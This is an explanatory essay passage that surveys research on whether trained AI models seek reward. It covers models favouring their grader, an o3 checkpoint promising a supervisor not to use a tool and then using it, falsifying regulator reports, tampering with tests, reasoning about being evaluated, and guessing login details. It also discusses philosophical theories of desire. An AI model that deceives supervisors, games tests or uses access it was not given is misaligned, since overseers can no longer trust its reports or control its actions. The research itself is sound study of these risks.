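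Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The team's estimated probability that the gap grew rounds to 1.000 in each case. Gaps in comparisons without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it read about anyone's preferences.

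The results varied considerably around this average. On the short Python tasks, the gap clearly grew against every opponent. On realistic programming exercises, the probability that it had grown was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the opponent. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

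Recall is also the most serious rival explanation for the overall trend. The late checkpoint's reasoning referred more often to what it had read, so it might have followed the grader more only because it recalled the grader more. The team therefore kept only the answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's answers, keeping at most 1.1% on each of the ten sets with a moral conflict. Better recall doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

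The evidence has another gap. People expect a code grader to check coding style, and a model that has become a better programmer might connect the two more readily. The team wanted to set the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to coding style, but has not done so.

### A broken promise

Quotation marks have no moral stakes, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The new documents described tasks that an agent couldn't finish without breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

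In the test, the model can get the permissions it needs only by promising a supervisor that it will never use a certain tool, and it can finish the coding task only by using that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it made the promise and broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

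The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A model that followed the leadership would have done the opposite, keeping its promise in the left-hand column and breaking it in the right-hand one. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

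The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that it learned to lie from them. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, lowering the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets contain so much about honesty.

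So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. This is a practical concern because a developer who tested such a model while it believed honesty was being graded would find it honest, but would learn little about how it behaves when it believes otherwise.

In one run the team chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. This is close to what the signal rider does on the ring. However, part of the effect may arise because the test closely resembles the situations in the documents. The experiments on coding style don't have this problem, and their trend was less uniform.

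### Models that learned to exploit tests

A model that learns to cheat on its coding tests may have picked up a trick or become generally interested in its grader. A trick for passing tests has nothing to do with quotation marks, so the measure can help tell the two apart.

Redwood Research had trained two models for its own purposes, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5. Both got reward whenever their solutions passed the tests, and both learned to interfere with the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original models the same documents on coding style, which did not mention cheating.

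| Model | Mean gap towards the grader, original | Mean gap after learning to exploit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The other styles followed the same trend. On the other task sets, the cheating models also generally favored the grader more than the original models did, except for Kimi K2.5 on the set with the promise, where the results were too noisy to use. The results fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5 did.

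This is probably the best evidence so far against the idea that reward training produces only habits. Nobody had rewarded the gpt-oss-120b model for using comprehensions when its grader liked them. It combined a new belief about the grader with a tendency it had acquired on other tasks, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined what they knew about the lever with a new dislike of the food. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader by 33 points too, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models or to models trained to cheat.

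It is unknown how far this result extends, because the rise during training comes from a single training run of one model, and nearly all the tasks were short and simple. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the team had to adjust its documents and methods many times before the measure worked. Each figure also comes from one round of training on the documents. When the team repeated one round five times with a smaller model, the rates stayed within four to six points of each other, but the repetitions shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

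### Does the model want the reward, or something the reward brings?

A model may follow its grader for approval itself or, like Mallen's schemers, to get something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their measure can't distinguish them, since either kind of model would write comprehensions when its grader favored them.

One commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought that the hint about odd and even numbers could separate models that want immediate reward from models that want influence after training. A model that wanted later influence would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial, so a model that follows the hint probably just wants the immediate reward. Mallen's proposed honest tests rely on the same reasoning. One of the experimenters disagreed, because the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch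 it or that people intended it to follow the hint. It could also have reasoned, correctly, that developers don't carry out expensive retraining just because a model got a toy problem wrong. The experimenter's argument is stronger, because the test works only on a model that believes following the hint could reduce its later influence.

The tests also don't distinguish a model that wants to satisfy its grader from one that wants the number the grader produces. Nobody offered these models a button like the one in test (c), so the results don't meet Turner's conditions for conceding, which require a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself. In the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), a model could influence its reward signal but very rarely did.

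### Reasoning about graders

Researchers can also look for reward-seeking by reading models' written reasoning. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) traces such reasoning through the same stretch of o3's training. *Metagaming* here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character doesn't have. A model that is supposed to fill in a safety log is metagaming if it reasons about which keywords the scoring program looks for.

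Metagaming became more common during training, both on tests of alignment and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on a task about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also looked through its files for a grader more often.

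Thinking about a grader is not the same as obeying it. On one task the model reasoned about more and more possible sources of reward as training went on, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. The later alignment training had mixed effects too:

| Task | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
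| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| A log that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The result in the last row may be a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for its own reasons or learned to stop writing about graders. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies.

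Models can also aim their actions at the grader without saying so in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Signs of a grader inside the network

Anthropic looked for thoughts about graders that a model does not write down. The study, reported in the system card it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, examined a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 during training on coding tasks. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at a given word into a written description. They checked whether the descriptions for 50 words from each transcript mentioned grading.

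Many of the descriptions mentioned grading, nearly always when the model had written nothing about it. Most of these noted only that somebody would grade the work. Some suggested that the model was considering how an action would look to the grader, and almost all of those came from environments that Anthropic had already judged easy to exploit, where another model acted as the grader. In those environments, both kinds of description became more common as training went on, but those that only noted the grading increased more.

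The autoencoder's output is sometimes made up, so the researchers checked it with probes. They took the difference between the model's activity on prompts about writing code and its activity on prompts about writing code that a grader will score, and used that difference as a direction to look for. Transcripts that the autoencoder had flagged lay further along this direction. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into thousands of separate features, found no usable feature for grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the idea is too complex for a single feature, or that its way of interpreting features wasn't good enough.

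To test whether the awareness had any effect, the researchers pushed the model's activity away from it. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct less, and announced less often that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward in these environments also fell, which suggests that the grader had been rewarding these behaviours. But the content of its solutions and its approach to them hardly changed, and it did not start to misbehave seriously. The researchers did not test whether increasing the awareness would make the model exploit its grader more.

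When the researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the same superficial habits of presentation became less common. Grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must also trigger these habits. In real use inside the company, the model showed little grader awareness.

The evidence on other Claude models is similar but less detailed. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in its writing during training, the model mentioned graders more often in coding environments than in alignment environments. On matched coding tasks, it mentioned them about as often as Claude Opus 5 did. It also cheated successfully at or near the lowest rate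 of any recent model, so a model that openly thinks about a grader does not necessarily exploit it.

### Formats and routines

The same system card describes a case that is harder to classify. Some environments in which the model operated a computer had mistakenly rewarded it for guessing login details, and it then did so in other environments too. The model may have inferred what its graders reward, or it may have formed a habit that fit many similar screens. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

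Reward training mostly strengthened routines in a much smaller model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and tracked the same internal features throughout training. The features that grew stronger were mostly for arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Features for the content of the problems, such as objects and units, grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

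Du and colleagues tested a language model that was rewarded for correct answers in a particular format. They scored it in two ways, one requiring the format and one ignoring it. Brief training raised the strict score a lot and the lenient score much less. The model could already solve many of the problems and had mainly learned to put its answers in the required format.

They then took the untrained model and artificially strengthened the same features, without any reward training.

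| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with the features strengthened | 19.2% | 60.0% |

A few layout features therefore reproduced most of the reward's effect, and none of them needed to represent a grader. Training for another 2,000 steps did bring a modest but real gain in mathematics, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%.

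This is consistent with the findings on o3, since a general interest in graders is of little use to a model that trains on one kind of problem. But Du and colleagues did not test whether their model's new routine depended on a belief about reward. To find out, someone would have to convince the trained model that the wrapper no longer earns reward, then check whether the model keeps using it.

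## Which of these states would count as wanting something?

Researchers could know how a circling rider learned, what its network represents and how it would ride on every other track, and still disagree about whether it wants anything. Some philosophers define desire by how an agent would act, others by what makes it learn, and others by where its behaviour came from. A rider that wants approaches under one definition can therefore want nothing under another.

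### A tendency to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In the theory's simplest form, an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about. All three riders would then desire to circle, but a person who stutters would also desire to stutter. Most philosophers who hold the theory therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

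If the approach rider's predictions about distance are beliefs, it wants approaches, and the signal rider likewise wants a high number on the counter. The habit rider wants nothing, because it predicts nothing and so has no beliefs about what its turns will bring about.

A strict philosopher could deny that any rider has beliefs, for instance because a real belief can also show up in what the believer says. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) answers this objection for Tesber, an imagined self-driving taxi whose main aim is profit. Tesber runs over a man lying in a dark lane because it calculates that stopping would lose time and that nobody will find out. The paper replies that such a strict standard would also deny beliefs to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia, and that any standard loose enough to include these will include Tesber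 or something much like it. The first half of the reply is convincing, but the second is less so, because a rat can use what it knows about a lever for many purposes, while the approach rider uses its predictions for one. Still, that is a difference of degree, and the definition doesn't require a belief to have many uses.

Warren Quinn raised a different problem with a character called Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Quinn concluded that a disposition to bring something about is not enough for desire. The approach rider looks rather like Radioman, since nothing about it favours approaches except its disposition to make them. One difference is that Radioman presumably has other concerns, which make his disposition look like an intrusion, while the approach rider has none.

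### The most useful description

According to Daniel Dennett, an agent has a desire if we can reliably predict what it will do by ascribing that desire to it, along with suitable beliefs. Nothing in particular has to be going on inside the agent. Altehenger and colleagues think it is fairly obvious that many AI systems have desires in this sense.

On the ring alone, there is little reason to say that a rider wants anything, because a four-line table predicts every turn. Suppose the designer builds 20 new tracks with 10 junctions each. A table of the approach rider's turns would need 200 lines, and someone would have to watch the rider to fill them in. If we instead assume that it wants to get nearer as often as possible, we can predict all 200 turns in advance from a map. The same assumption fails for the habit rider, which makes its old turn wherever a junction looks like the exit. So on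 Dennett's view, the approach rider wants approaches and the habit rider doesn't.

Dennett also accepts that sometimes there is no fact about which of two things an agent wants. If two desires predict the same behaviour in every situation the agent could meet, nothing else makes one ascription right. A rider that likes approaching the goal and one that likes retreating from it can circle in the same way, but they would behave differently on a one-way road that leads away from the goal, so there is a fact about which of the two a circling rider likes.

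Ned Block's objection to views like Dennett's is that a big enough lookup table could copy anyone's behaviour. Someone could list the approach rider's response to every possible track and build a second rider that only looks up the answers. On Dennett's view, the two riders want the same thing. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether desires are supposed to explain behaviour or only summarise it.

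### What drives learning

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the things people associate with desire, such as action and pleasure, and that the system's output is a kind of unconscious learning. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. On this view, if a dancer's brain reinforces the step he just took whenever he sees his partner smile, he wants his partner to smile.

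On the ring, getting nearer to the goal triggers learning, so on this theory the rider wants to get nearer. The reward number is part of the mechanism that responds to this event. The rider could want the number only if its learning responded to a representation of the number, such as a camera image of the counter.

On Schroeder's theory, how the rider chooses its actions doesn't affect what it wants. If the same procedure trained all three riders, all three want approaches, even the signal rider, which would stop approaching at once if it could press a button that raised the counter instead. That is an odd consequence, but Schroeder accepts odder ones, including that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires.

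A well-trained rider hardly learns from its approaches, but this is less of a problem than it seems. At γ = 0.99, an accurate table gives distance 3 a value of about 50.5 and the next position a value of about 50. When the rider moves from one to the other and receives its reward of 1, the TD error is

1 + 0.99 × 50 − 50.5 = 0.

The rider learns nothing from the approach because the table predicted it exactly. But Schroeder's theory concerns *standing* desires, the kind people have even while asleep. Someone has a standing desire for a thing if they are organised so that representing it would contribute to a learning signal. An approach that the table had not predicted would still produce that signal.

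By the same reasoning, a rider whose designer has only paused its learning may still have its desire, as a sleeping person does. If the designer deletes the training procedure and keeps only the policy, approaches no longer have a learning process to act on, and the desire is gone. Yet the rider makes the same turns after the deletion as before, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants desires to explain actions.

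Schroeder's theory also fits people better than machines because a person's representations and reward system are in one brain. In the bicycle experiments, the designers' program computed the reward, and the policy may never have represented distance. If the rider is the policy alone, it has no reward system and so no desires. If the rider includes the training program, it wants to get nearer, even though the policy may contain no information about how near it is. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining Tesber with its learning mechanism on board, but many trained systems are not built that way.

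Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI and agency, argued in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) that Schroeder's theory fails to separate desires from basic drives, which influence action differently. The approach reward looks more like a drive, because the designer put it there and nothing the rider learns can change what triggers it.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) still bases desire on the reward system, but ties it to expected reward rather than received reward. In his example, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder's theory implies that she wanted them all along, or wanted something they happened to provide, such as the taste of chicken. Pober finds it more natural to say that she formed the desire after tasting them. His main argument is that a desire has to come before the action it causes,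 whereas received reward comes afterwards. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected tying desire to expected reward because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober thinks this objection rests on a mistaken idea of what desires must be like.

A rider can still expect reward after training ends. A frozen rider built like MuZero expects a reward for each approach, so it comes close to wanting approaches in Pober's sense. A rider with a table expects reward from its turn at the exit, but not from approaches as such. A PPO rider without its critic may expect nothing. Pober also requires that signs of the desired thing can trigger learning, so no frozen rider fully meets his definition.

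### When training rewards only the means

An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. An *instrumental* desire is a desire for something as a means to an end, and it requires both a desire for the end and a belief that the means makes the end more likely. The designer of the ring wants approaches instrumentally, because they usually lead to the goal.

The rider doesn't inherit this arrangement. When training rewards only approaches, they serve no further end for the approach rider, so if it wants them at all, it wants them for their own sake. The signal rider, by contrast, wants approaches as a means of raising the counter.

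With the arrival bonus back in place, a rider could want both approaches and arrival for their own sakes. If it values one arrival as much as w approaches, leaving is worth 1 + w and circling is worth 49.5, so it circles unless w is above 48.5. A rider could value an arrival 40 times as much as an approach and still never go to the goal, so circling doesn't prove that a rider is indifferent to the goal.

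A means can also become an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Schroeder's example of a young child who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. The mother's presence often comes just before both, so reward learning makes the child want her presence for itself, whether or not the child understands how she helps. On the ring, distance 3 has the highest stored value, about 50.5, because both of the lap's approaches still lie ahead. A rider that came to want whatever regularly precedes its rewards might want to be there, even though it is as far from the goal as the ring allows. To test whether this want had become intrinsic, the designer could block the track beyond distance 3, show the rider the block, and see whether it still went there.

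### What is the frog snapping at?

Schroeder built on Fred Dretske's work, which held that an agent's desires determine which events drive its learning. Dretske also had a theory of what makes behaviour an action. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out its three conditions: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers them. For Dretske, the bird's visual state now represents red pellets, because its correlation with them helps explain why it came to cause pecking.

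Even the habit rider passes this test. Some state inside it correlates with being at the exit, and training connected that state to the turn because of the correlation. On Dretske's account, the rider turns because it "thinks" it is at the exit, and it wants whatever drove the learning, which can be described in more than one way.

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem of *distal content* with a frog. Cells in the frog's eye respond to small dark moving spots, and the frog snaps when they fire. In a pond the spots are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at pellets in a laboratory. The ring has a counterpart for each thing the frog's state might be about.

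| What the frog's state might be about | Reason for saying so | Counterpart on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | They are what is normally there | Getting nearer to the goal |
| Small dark moving things | They are what the eye responds to | A falling reading on the distance sensor |
| Food | Snapping helped frogs survive only when it brought food | The reward number |

Ruth Millikan argued that the frog's visual signal represents food, so on her view a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander argued that it represents small dark moving things, so on her view the frog hasn't. If one follows Millikan in asking what made the behaviour persist, the answer for the agent on the ring seems to be the reward number. Training would have strengthened the turn even if a fault had delivered the number without an approach, but not if an approach had brought no number.

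But the reward number is more like a frog's number of descendants than its food. Food nourishes a frog whether or not evolution is still at work, whereas the reward number only changes the rider's policy. Hardly anyone thinks a frog snaps at food because it wants descendants. Similarly, the reward number can explain why the rider learned to circle without being what the rider wants.

That leaves the distance and the sensor reading. Dretske suggested that a state can be about something beyond the sense organ if the organism has several ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a rider has a distance sensor and can also see the goal marker. If someone tampers with the sensor, the rider might notice that the two disagree, trust its view of the marker and stop collecting false readings. That would be good evidence that it wants to get nearer. A rider with only the sensor cannot notice an error.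 We can say that it wants approaches and mistakes false readings for them, or that it wants falling readings, and no behavioural experiment will favour either description.

Some philosophers identify a desire by its function, meaning what the state is supposed to bring about. Altehenger and colleagues allow both learning and a designer's intentions to give an AI system's states their functions. These two sources normally agree, but they differ in a reward loop. Learning kept the turn at the exit because it led to more approaches, while the designer added the reward to bring the rider to the goal. It would be misleading to say that the rider wants to reach the goal and is very bad at it, because it has never had any tendency to go there. Someone who gave priority to the designer's intentions could still describe it that way.

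### Butlin on agents and goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that labels images, learns to produce the label "panda" when its internal state correlates with pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
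- That process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. It makes use of information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

All and only agents have goals in Butlin's sense. He goes through many kinds of system.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its labels do not affect which image comes next |
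| A learner that chooses among levers with different payouts | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces |
| A learner that averages the total reward following each action | Yes | Those totals depend on where the action led |
| Q-learning | Yes | It passes credit back to earlier moves |
| A planner that learns its own model | Yes | It compares sequences of actions |
| A planner whose programmer supplied the model | No | It does not learn |
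| A Q-learner with learning switched off | Yes | Its behaviour still comes from the right kind of learning |
| A network that learned from examples to imitate a Q-learner | No | Its own learning ignored where actions lead |

Circling is clearly instrumental behaviour. At the exit, the rider makes two moves that earn nothing, and training keeps them because two rewards follow. So a habit rider that learned by Sarsa or Q-learning is an agent whose goal is to get more reward. The policy-gradient rider that chose once per run between circling and leaving faced something like a choice between two levers, so it probably isn't an agent. A rider that follows the same four turns because its designer typed them in isn't an agent either.

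Two riders can therefore have identical tables and make identical turns, while only one has a goal. Butlin accepts this, and even accepts that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. A copied file is a harder case for him, and most trained systems reach their users as copies. The copy has learned nothing itself, but its contents come from learning of the right kind.

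Butlin considered basing agency on reasoning at the moment of choice instead. He objected that this would put AlexNet and a game-playing Q-learner in the same class, since neither reasons much about its output. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a position close to the one he rejected, arguing that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. By that standard, the approach rider and the signal rider are agents and the habit rider is not.

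Having a goal in Butlin's sense doesn't imply having a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, summarises two conditions for desire that Butlin added in later work on language agents, which are language models with memory and the means to act. First, the agent must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its choices can succeed or fail by how well they serve the objective. Second, it must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them cohere, for example by dropping one that keeps frustrating another. Radioman's urge doesn't meet the second condition, because it is cut off from his other concerns. The approach rider arguably meets the first, but it has a single fixed end and so has no other desires to make coherent with it.

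By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some language agents already have desires on most leading theories of mind. According to the Sorbonne slides, the paper holds that something is a puppet, with no mental states, if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out the rider whose designer typed in its turns, but not the original bicycle agent, because nobody planned for it to ride in circles. That doesn't show that the bicycle agent wants anything. It is hard to say whether coherence is necessary for desire or just typical of people, who have many desires to reconcile.

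### Feeling good about it

Some philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could want anything in this sense, since nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin set consciousness aside and asked which states in a machine could play the part of a good or bad feeling. Such a state must evaluate something, such as a stimulus or an imagined future, and it probably has to feed into further processing instead of directly causing an action. He said a state that makes you turn left at a junction because of past conditioning would not qualify, and that describes the habit rider at the exit almost exactly. In model-free training, the reward arrives after the network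 has processed its input, so it can't be how the network evaluates that input.

Butlin considers the value network of AlphaGo, the Go program, a better candidate. It assesses imagined positions before the program moves, without further training. A Q-learner's action values seem to him more like an urge to act, because they come at the end of the process. An approach rider that plans could therefore have states that play the role of liking an approach, if it were conscious, but one that uses a table probably could not.

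### Facts and words

The main theories compare as follows, assuming that reinforcement learning produced all three riders.

| Account | Signal rider | Approach rider | Habit rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition combined with belief | Wants a high counter | Wants approaches | Wants nothing |
| Dennett | Wants a high counter | Wants approaches | Wants nothing worth ascribing |
| Schroeder, training procedure attached | Wants approaches | Wants approaches | Wants approaches |
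| Schroeder, training procedure deleted | Wants nothing | Wants nothing | Wants nothing |
| Butlin's goals | Has the goal of more reward | Has the goal of more reward | Has the goal of more reward |

Much of this disagreement is about words. Butlin gives the habit rider a goal and a dispositional theorist denies that it wants anything, but both expect it to make the same turn after circling has stopped bringing rewards or approaches. Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stipulates that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts when circumstances change. Nobody needs to dispute this stipulation, and it gives a clear answer for each rider.

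Schroeder and Pober think "desire" names whatever in the brain plays the role people attribute to desires, much as "water" turned out to name H₂O, so they would not agree that they are only choosing a word. A reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Schroeder's argument relies on equating reward in learning theory with reward in the ordinary sense, which is something one deserves or has knowingly worked for.

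Even if Schroeder is right about people, his method may give no answer for the riders. It works if a single structure underlies action, learning and pleasure. In the signal rider, a search chooses the actions, a separate program does the learning, and perhaps nothing feels pleasure. Once designers have divided these jobs among different parts, we could know all the facts about the system and still be unable to say which part is the real desire.

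Other questions about the riders do have factual answers, whatever "want" means. These include whether a rider predicts the outcomes of its turns, whether it will give up approaches for a higher counter, and, if it has two ways of judging distance, which one it relies on when they disagree.

The choice of definition matters more when a moral question depends on it. On some theories of welfare, satisfying someone's desires makes their life go better, so blocking the ring might be bad for a rider that wants approaches. But AI & Humanity Lab's *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many people who hold such theories count only *genuine* desires, to exclude compulsions. A rider could therefore want approaches by the dispositional definition and still be no worse off when someone blocks the ring.
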